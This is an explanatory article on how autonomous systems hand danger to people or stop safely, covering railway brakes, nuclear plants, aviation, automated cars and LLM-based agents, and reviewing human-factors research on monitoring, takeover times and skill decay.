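# Handing danger to people or stopping safely: how autonomous systems escalate and fail safe, from railways to LLM-based agents

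## What can a machine do when it meets a danger it cannot handle?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Any of them can meet a danger it cannot handle, because a sensor fails, a part wears out, or a situation comes up that the designers never considered. Engineers can design the system to pass the situation to a person or to bring itself into a condition where it does no harm. Railways, industrial plants, aircraft, robots and automated cars combine the two approaches in different ways, and developers of software agents now face the same choice.

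A train that loses brake pressure stops, even if nobody notices the leak. Compressed air keeps the brakes released, and when the pressure drops, each vehicle applies its own brakes with air stored on board. An airliner that loses its airspeed readings has to keep flying because it cannot stop in midair. The crew and the remaining equipment must hold it at a safe speed until it lands.

### Safe states and kinds of failure

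The stopped train is in a safe state, one in which a system can remain without causing harm. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state slightly less strictly, as one that poses no "unreasonable risk". This is closer to how safety engineers work, since almost nothing has zero risk. A design is fail-safe if a fault or a loss of power puts it in a safe state without anyone acting. The British *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* already let the Board of Trade order railways to fit passenger trains with brakes that were "self-applying in the event of any failure" in the continuity of their action. Yet Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, remarked that nobody had ever precisely defined the fail-safe quality of railway brakes.

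A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault because stopping at once would be dangerous. The usual example is the twin-engine airliner. If one engine fails, the other is enough to fly and land the aircraft in the situations its operators expect (*Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure*, 2014).

Writers on automated driving use these words loosely, often without defining them, and Stolte and colleagues tried to define them more precisely. Under any combination of faults, they call a system fail-safe if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and fail-unsafe if it is not in a safe state. If the system is in a safe state and still does its job, the term depends on its available performance. It is fail-operational if it can perform at least as well as a fault-free system, and fail-degraded if it cannot, like a car engine whose "limp home" mode allows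 the trip to go on at reduced speed. Other authors call a system fail-operational even if it keeps only a minimal service, as engineers do in everyday talk.

Their example of electronic steering shows why a component and the system it belongs to can need different labels. Two motors push the steering rack. If one develops a fault and stops applying torque, that is the fail-safe response for that motor. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the torque needed, and fail-degraded if it can supply only some of it. With no second motor, the same fail-safe response would leave a moving car without steering. Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing whom Stolte and colleagues cite, made the general point that a safe state is a property of the object being controlled, not of the computer controlling it.

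The labels also apply only to particular faults in particular circumstances. A train with a burst brake pipe should stop, but stopping may be wrong if the train is on fire in a tunnel. For automated vehicles, the "minimal risk condition" is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot finish its trip. Stolte and colleagues found two readings of this term in draft and published standards. On one of them, the condition may still carry unacceptable risk, as when the car has stopped in a lane of fast traffic.

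### Stop, slow down, ask or hand over

A system that meets a danger it cannot handle has four options. It can stop, continue in a reduced mode (at lower speed or with fewer functions), ask a person for a decision and wait for the answer, or give a person control.

Asking and giving control are both forms of escalation, in which a system passes a decision or task to a person because it has reached a limit, is unsure or faces a danger. A person who answers a question needs to understand the question, but one who takes direct control of a running process, which is called a handover, needs to understand the whole situation and manage it as fast as it unfolds. In a car, a handover starts with a takeover request, usually a sound and a warning on the display.

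A machine can combine these options. For example, a car can slow down while it asks the driver to take over, then stop if the driver does nothing. Much of the design work goes into choosing that last step, because a system that escalates also needs a response for when nobody answers.

### Levels of automation and supervisory control

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. The report studied vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate remotely under water. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, then narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level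 10 it need not inform anyone.

For emergencies, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what the system does when a person is asleep, busy or confused and doesn't respond. A level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead with the action. Neither is safer in general. Waiting for approval protects people even when they are inattentive if doing nothing is harmless, but it is dangerous if doing nothing leads to a crash.

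Later scales built on this one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the development from the undersea work to the levels of driving automation published by SAE, the American engineering society, and then to autonomy levels for software agents.

Sheridan's other lasting contribution was the idea of supervisory control, in which a computer runs the fast, continuous part of a process and a person directs the computer at a higher level. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six jobs for the person: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening in emergencies or taking manual control, and learning from experience.

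The computer took over the fast loop partly because people were too slow. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, described this arrangement as a way around the signal delay in remote manipulators. It also helped where there was no delay, since avoiding a collision or a dropped object sometimes took quicker reactions than a distant operator could provide. Yet the fifth job on the list still requires the operator to step in when something goes wrong, possibly in a hurry. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this tension famous as an irony of automation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to software agents.

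### The time condition

Whether a handover can work at all is partly a matter of arithmetic. Four things have to happen before the harm does:

time to detect + time to alert + time to understand + time to act < time left before harm

For a handover to work, the system must detect the problem, its signal must reach the person, the person must understand what is happening, and the person's action must take effect. If these steps together take longer than the time left, the handover is not a safeguard, however well trained or willing the person is.

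Consider a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with sensors that detect obstacles up to 100 metres ahead. At that speed, an obstacle at the edge of the sensors' range is 3.3 seconds away. A driver who has been reading might need 7 seconds to look up, work out the situation and respond, though this figure is illustrative and measured takeover times vary a good deal. In 7 seconds the vehicle would travel 210 metres, more than twice the sensors' range, so handing control to the driver cannot be the safeguard against this obstacle.

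The vehicle has less than 3.3 seconds to react, because it also needs distance to brake. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 56 metres to stop. That leaves 44 metres, or roughly a second and a half, in which to start braking. This is too short for a human driver to take over, but a computer can brake in time if the sensors recognise the obstacle. Driving more slowly also gives more time. At about 14 metres per second (51 km/h), the vehicle takes 7 seconds to cover the same 100 metres, though that figure does not allow for braking. Continuing in a reduced mode can therefore provide the time that a handover needs.

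Nuclear engineers have long done this calculation formally. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* starts with the time between the reactor trip (its automatic shutdown) and the outcome that everyone wants to avoid. The analyst subtracts the delay before operators receive a cue, the median time they take to respond, and the time they need to physically carry out the action. The remainder is the margin. Because the calculation uses the median response time, a margin of zero means that about half of all responses come too late. A designer who wants a dependable safeguard therefore has to plan for slow responses as well as typical ones.

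GlobalSpec's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) summarises an American standard that uses time requirements to determine whether operators may perform a given safety action or whether it must be automatic. This question was open in 1978. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* recounts that plants of that period relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. At some of them, after a loss of coolant, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting fresh water to recirculating it. The time they had depended on the size of the break in the pipe. The time left before harm is therefore rarely a single number, and the worst break sets the requirement.

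Designers can also give people more time by making the alarm sound earlier. At one plant unit that the NRC describes, automatic valves perform part of this switchover, and operators complete the rest in more than ten manual steps after an alarm signals low water in the storage tank. The engineers set the alarm level high enough to leave a certain amount of time for those steps.

### Two facts that settle most designs

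The choice among the four options depends mostly on whether the system can reach a safe state and how much time there is.

If the machine can reach a safe state and time is short, it should go there by itself. If there is more time, it can ask a person first and go to the safe state if no answer comes. If it cannot reach a safe state, operation has to continue. A person can take over if there is time. Otherwise the machine has to carry on with whatever equipment it has left, so its builders have to make it fail-operational.

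| System | Safe state within reach? | Time before harm | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Yes, standing still on the track | Often seconds | Automatic braking |
| Chemical reactor | Usually, but cooling may have to continue | Seconds to hours, depending on the reaction | Automatic trip for fast dangers, operators for slow ones |
| Airliner | Only on the ground | Seconds near the ground, longer at altitude | Duplicate equipment and pilots |
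| Software agent | Often before an action, less clearly after it | As long as the agent waits, then almost none | A pause and a question to a person |

The placings in the table are rough, and a single system's place can change. The train is the easy case, since its safe state is so good that the time column hardly matters. A chemical reactor also has a safe state, but it is harder to maintain. Closing the feed valves does not end a reaction already under way in the vessel, and if the mixture gives off heat, something has to keep removing it. At the other extreme, HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014), from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, gives a flying aeroplane as its example of a system for which stopping is a catastrophic failure.

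The software agents in the last row are mostly LLM-based agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a company's database, so that it can act over many steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most such agents are not fully autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts them by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver mostly answers permission prompts, which are requests to approve one action before it runs. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

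Unlike driving, an agent's work can usually wait. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms on which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, the person can confirm the action or, under "return of control", change its details or add context before it runs. This is much less demanding than taking over a moving vehicle, because no one is in immediate danger while the person decides.

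The advantage lasts only until the agent acts. A command that deletes files or sends a payment takes effect in moments, so an agent that did not pause beforehand has no time left to escalate. Switching the agent off may not produce a safe state either. Kopetz's point applies here, because when an agent is stopped halfway through moving customer records, the agent is idle but the records are split between two places, and some may be in neither. It is far less settled what counts as a safe state for software than for trains, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists what happens after someone uses the off switch among its open questions.

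## Why were the hardest moments left to people?

A person who has to step in when an automatic system fails takes over when the job is hardest, often with little warning. This arrangement, which psychologists were warning against as early as 1951, grew largely out of a seemingly sensible way of dividing work between people and machines.

### Fitts's list

That year, a group of ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the American board planning the future of air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day. They thought people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, drawing on long experience and working out general rules from particular cases. Machines were better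 at speed, power, routine work, calculation, storing information briefly and doing several things at once. Engineers came to call this comparison Fitts's list.

If designers give each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, the machine gets everything they can specify in advance, and the person gets whatever calls for improvisation and judgement, including most emergencies. Fitts and colleagues saw human flexibility as insurance against a complete breakdown.

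Yet they also urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines failed. An air traffic controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without knowing what the traffic was doing just before it, and they considered monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping people alert. They recommended instead that people do the active work and machines check them, for example by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They noted that railways already worked this way, with people keeping traffic moving while mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions. They acknowledged that some of their statements about human ability were little better than informed opinion.

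Three decades later, the arrangement they had warned against was the standard forecast. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, remarked that papers on automation almost had to begin by saying that the operator would become a monitor who takes over when necessary. Microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of a pilot's work, and airlines had a strong reason to want this, since one analysis of a major US carrier suggested that using 3% less fuel could raise its profits by 23%. Wiener and Curry thought the question had shifted from whether engineers could automate a task to whether they should.

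One of their examples is the crash of a twin-engine Nord 262 after take-off from Los Angeles in 1979. The aircraft had a device that sensed a loss of engine power and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device turned the blades on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was still pulling, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, where people died. The device was designed to help with an ordinary engine failure, but it also gave the crew a new and stranger problem by making a working engine appear to have failed.

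Designers sometimes leave such problems to people without expecting them to succeed. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense in *Artificial Stupidity* that "when we don't know how to do something, we just hand the control back". He added that the person might have no chance of success.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this habit leaves people badly placed. She described a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them from the system, but still leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are often an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support in doing them. Mostly, the operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

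Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of watching, the expert may control the process like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

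The ability to diagnose faults declines too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching alone does not replace this practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn those skills.

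Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. They can act at once on very little information, or spend time finding out more while the situation gets worse.

Vigilance experiments had already found that people cannot watch for rare events for long. Bainbridge added that monitoring a computer is "an impossible task" if engineers installed it because it makes decisions better than a person. Such a computer decides faster, using more data and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and human judgement is a poor test if the engineers chose the computer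 because that judgement was not good enough for the task.

According to Breaking Defense, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries were in a mode in 2003 that fired on incoming threats unless an operator intervened. Much of their software came from an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile, and it was still biased towards shooting. Neither Army leaders nor operators understood this bias. A battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The operators could have stopped the launch, but they did not know enough about the software to see why they should.

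The Army responded by putting the launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. When a sensor glitch looked like an incoming missile, an officer told the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning they should prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired at once and killed a US Navy pilot.

Bainbridge offered few measurements of her own, and the studies she cited on computer assistance had mixed results. In one, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her argument is most convincing for rare emergencies in otherwise reliable systems, where operators get the least practice.

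### When to leave the operator out

Bainbridge also gave a rule for deciding which emergency responses to automate. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Processes that must be stabilised instead, such as flying an aircraft, are harder. If the response can safely wait for several minutes, an operator can handle it. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

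This last part is demanding because it does not let a company that cannot automate a fast response assign it to an operator and treat the danger as covered.

For somewhat slower failures, she thought operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised until these were automatic. This takes frequent training on a realistic simulator. If there are more actions than a person can perform in time, the machine has to do some of them. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need general strategies for solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

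### Is the trouble automation or silence?

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted much of this analysis, but in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) he blamed poor feedback to the people in charge. One of his examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could. By then, the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

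Norman asked what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that he had to keep correcting more and more, and the crew would have looked for the reason. The captain would still not have been flying the plane, but would have known about the problem.

Norman also described a 1979 crash that involved no automation. A commuter aircraft was approaching Cape Cod too low, and the captain did not answer the first officer's warnings. The captain seldom answered anyway, so the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead. The crash supports Norman's claim that people can lose track of a situation without automation. It also weakens his comparison with the autopilot, because human colleagues do not always speak up or take over. In a United Airlines simulator study,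 captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and 25% of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

Norman argued that feedback must do more than make information available. An autopilot that compensates for a fuel leak turns the control wheel, so an attentive crew could notice the problem. Yet when Norman took part in an informal re-run of such an incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer did not notice the wheel's position, despite having read the report on the original incident.

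Norman wanted designers either to make automation less intelligent, by removing some of it, or to make it intelligent enough to keep the crew informed much as a good colleague does. He admitted that nobody yet knew a general way to do the second. A programmer could easily add a warning for excessive steering correction, but the next failure would involve something else, and a separate alarm for every possible problem would overwhelm the crew.

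Bainbridge had already asked for part of this. She pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". But better feedback mainly helps a person notice and understand a problem. It does not restore a skill they have not used for a year, and it does not help if the failure is over before they can react. Bainbridge therefore also called for regular practice and automatic responses.

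The other remedy, which Fitts and colleagues had proposed, was to have machines monitor people, and it has some practical support. Wiener and Curry noted that designers can automate monitoring without automating control. Their best example is the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are flying too close to the ground. After the US Congress required it in 1974, far fewer aircraft hit terrain, although pilots complained about its frequent false alarms.

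### People as a source of safety

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply Bainbridge's idea of irony to specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. They argue that these specialists have treated people as unreliable components and tried to control how their performance varies through training, procedures, design and automation. But real work never goes quite as its designers imagined, so people adapt to make it work. For example, anaesthetic teams had to set up a new monitoring display by hand before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in the patient's blood pressure.

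Hollnagel and Dekker also reject an assumption behind Fitts's list, that a designer can replace a person with a machine in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The assumption is true only if the parts do not interact. They say that Bainbridge never addressed it explicitly, though much of her paper describes what happens when it is wrong.

They are less fair to Fitts himself. They quote him as saying "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", but the sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook on mechanics. The foreword to the 1951 report quotes it as an example of an older view, then welcomes the newer principle that engineers should fit machines to people.

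Hollnagel and Dekker propose a different remedy from Bainbridge's practice and Norman's feedback. They would first find out how people do the work by asking them what gets in their way and what "stupidest thing" the organisation asks of them. They would then keep variation in the work within acceptable limits rather than try to eliminate it. This approach could expose a handover that doesn't work in practice, but they do not test whether it prevents accidents.

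### Other reasons for keeping a person

People remain partly because not everything can be automated. Organisations also keep them to handle events that nobody foresaw. Written procedures cannot cover these events either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Automating a rare operation may also cost more than the product justifies.

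Bainbridge added that the public will not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Wiener and Curry thought that an airliner without a crew would be socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future. They expected pilots to keep making the major decisions because of complexity, software costs, social pressure and legal liability.

Certification can affect what a crew has to cope with, too. Hollnagel and Dekker describe software on the Boeing 737 MAX that was meant to smooth over the plane's differences from earlier 737s for certification. Pilots did not know the software existed, and in two fatal accidents they had to respond when it forced the nose down.

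### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in the system also affects who gets blamed after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

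Elish's definition does not require that anyone intended the operator to bear the responsibility. According to EPIC's summary, the person may bear it "accidentally or intentionally". The comparison with a car's crumple zone can still suggest that companies put operators there for that purpose, since engineers design crumple zones deliberately.

Wiener and Curry expected liability to help keep decisions with pilots, which is some evidence that it influences design, but this was only a prediction by two researchers. A manufacturer might keep a pilot in charge because the law is unclear, without planning to blame the pilot for a fault in the machine. Cherepinsky gave a simpler explanation, that designers hand back control when they do not know what else to do. The operator can end up with the blame in either case. To show that a company intended this, an investigator would need evidence from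 before the accident, such as records of why it gave the operator that role.

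## How well can a person take over from a machine?

Whether an operator deserves blame for a failed takeover depends partly on whether anyone in the same position could have done better. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s by giving volunteers, drivers and pilots a machine to watch and then making something go wrong. Taking over well means noticing the problem, reaching the controls, working out what is happening and bringing the process back to a steady state. People reach the controls fairly quickly, but the other steps can take much longer, and sometimes they fail at them.

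### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, turned their job into a laboratory task, which he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved one small step per second around a blank dial and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

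People watching Mackworth's pointer missed about 15% of its double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The pointer made 12 double jumps every half hour, far more often than a well-built automatic system fails.

His participants had nothing else to do and no machine to rely on. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested people in conditions closer to those of a cockpit. Their volunteers kept a target centred by hand and managed a fuel supply while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteer then had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

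People caught about four in five of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only about a third when it was constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. They could evidently see the faults, but had stopped looking often enough. Researchers call this complacency, meaning reduced checking of automation that has been working well. The word may be unfair, since the other two tasks also needed attention and the automation usually handled the gauges correctly. The finding is hard for designers to apply, because nobody would make a system less dependable just to keep its operator alert.

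It is less clear how much drivers stop watching the road in cars that steer and hold their speed but still need supervision. Some researchers reported that drivers looked away much more with the automation on, but findings overall were mixed, both on this and on whether partial automation changes a driver's mental workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025) therefore combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

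### Reaching the controls

Most of the data on how quickly people take over come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The experiments supplied 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

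Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the dangerous event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many researchers count the driver as having braked or steered once the brake pedal has moved by 10% or the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees. A driver can do either before knowing what the danger is. Some experiments also record when the driver looks back at the road and when they put their hands back on the wheel, but the 2.72 seconds is the time to the first intervention.

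Much of the variation comes from how much time the driver has. In one experiment, people braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with a long time limit than with a short one in the same experiment.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from earlier work on braking, between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they have reason to. Given time, drivers check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. When they have little time, they take over fast but sometimes brake or steer too hard, which can be dangerous. This may also explain why age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers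 may react more slowly but see more reason to take over at once.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without an emergency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the 26 participants were aged 20 to 52 and drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). They either monitored the system or read a newspaper. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

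Nobody was in danger, so we can't infer from the 25.7 seconds how long that driver would have taken in an emergency. But a response that slow is a reason for manufacturers not to base the warning time on the average, and Eriksson and Stanton want designers to allow for the whole range of drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more when the mean was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between means and standard deviations. Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore tend to slow some drivers much more.

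One earlier review judged anything under 7 seconds of warning too short for a fully distracted driver, and another thought 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure, because crashes may come from extreme cases that their data do not cover, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### Bringing the car back under steady control

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens after a driver takes over from the automation. Forty-six people drove a simulator, and the analysis covers 37 of them. The automation kept the car in its lane at up to 70 miles per hour on a three-lane motorway. In one drive, it switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds or more. In both, it came back on after a minute of manual driving, once the driver had the car steady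 near the centre of the lane.

Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds after the switch-off. The corrections then rose sharply and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. The car's position in the lane followed a similar pattern. When the automation switched off because drivers had looked away, their gaze also kept shifting for up to 40 seconds, but after a scheduled switch-off it stayed fairly steady on the centre of the road.

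At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. The drivers were still in control during those 40 seconds, on a gently curving road with nothing in front of them, but they steered less well than they would a minute later. The risk is that something else happens in that time, and Merat and colleagues call for research on how drivers would cope with sudden events then.

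They conclude that people resume control better when they expect the automation to switch off. Their comparison cannot fully establish this, because the unscheduled switch-offs happened only to drivers who were looking away. Some of the difference between the two drives therefore probably comes from distraction rather than surprise. About half the participants had also worked out by the third switch-off that the automation stayed on if they kept looking ahead.

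Eye tracking shows where a driver is looking but not what the driver has understood. Takeover time does not measure understanding either, though it gives some indication of the work involved. Drivers took about half a second longer to take over when there was other traffic, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the time needed to look around and assess the situation. Half a second is enough for a glance or two, but it is unlikely to be enough to learn what several nearby cars have been doing, which someone driving by hand would already know. A person who has been watching rather than controlling, and has lost this knowledge, is said to be "out of the loop".

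### More automation, harder failures

Automation can take over only part of a task, such as gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. In a hospital, one system might flag abnormal readings, and another might also choose the treatment. A designer can therefore ask how much help a person can have before they lose the ability to manage without it.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) addressed this with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and also by how well people did. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings match completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

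While the automation worked, performance tended to be better with more of it (tau of +0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse (−0.34) and to know less about what was going on (−0.29). The −0.34 figure comes from nine experiments, five of which found the decline in performance. Tau measures how consistently performance fell as automation increased, not how much it fell.

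The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this shift, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The result is still a reasonable basis for a cautious design rule that people who will have to take over should keep making at least some of the decisions.

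*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) gives this rule some support. In the partly automated condition, a computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Participants responded faster in a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. But they tracked less accurately when they did everything by hand than in either automated condition, so leaving more to the person can make routine performance worse.

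Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on degrees of automation can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems are different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, and would rather base design principles on observations of those workplaces. The 18 experiments give their doubts some weight, since only three used experts in realistic simulations and nearly all the others used students. A student who has practised a task for an hour has little skill to lose and little experience to fall back on. The trade-off is therefore good evidence of the direction of the risk, but a poor guide to how badly a trained crew would perform.

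### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose both their manual skill and their ability to diagnose faults. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) suggests that she was more right about diagnosis. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the computer showing them which way to steer, and then by hand using only the basic instruments.

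Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off. Still, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than on autopilot during the arrival, the only phase they flew both ways. They flew the approach to the runway only by hand, and strayed from the correct path just a few times. They had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. They strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' handling skills as rusty but mostly intact.

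The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight computer, they had to follow radio beacons and keep track of the route themselves, which none of them practised. They remembered how to operate the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

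The researchers also made three instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the faults:

| Failure | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Wrong compass heading | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
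| False airspeed on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 slowed until the stall warning went off |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but this did not keep the aircraft out of trouble. For the first two faults, other cockpit instruments still showed the right value, yet about a third of the pilots did not visibly check them. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power.

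The study did not test the same pilots earlier, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, also had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions, which made the job harder than it would be with a real crew. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their control skills well, but not their ability to recall procedures, keep track of position or recognise abnormal situations.

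Hand-flying skills may decay more than these two studies suggest. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots flew an approach and landing on basic instruments, and their level of practice and training made a significant difference. Casner and colleagues themselves recommend some extra practice without the aids and warn that their result assumes pilots learn these skills thoroughly in the first place.

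Their 747 pilots also answered a question about their thoughts roughly every two minutes. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With 16 pilots, these correlations are uncertain, and their cause is unclear. Habitual daydreaming might weaken a pilot's skills, or less skilled pilots might follow the flight less closely.

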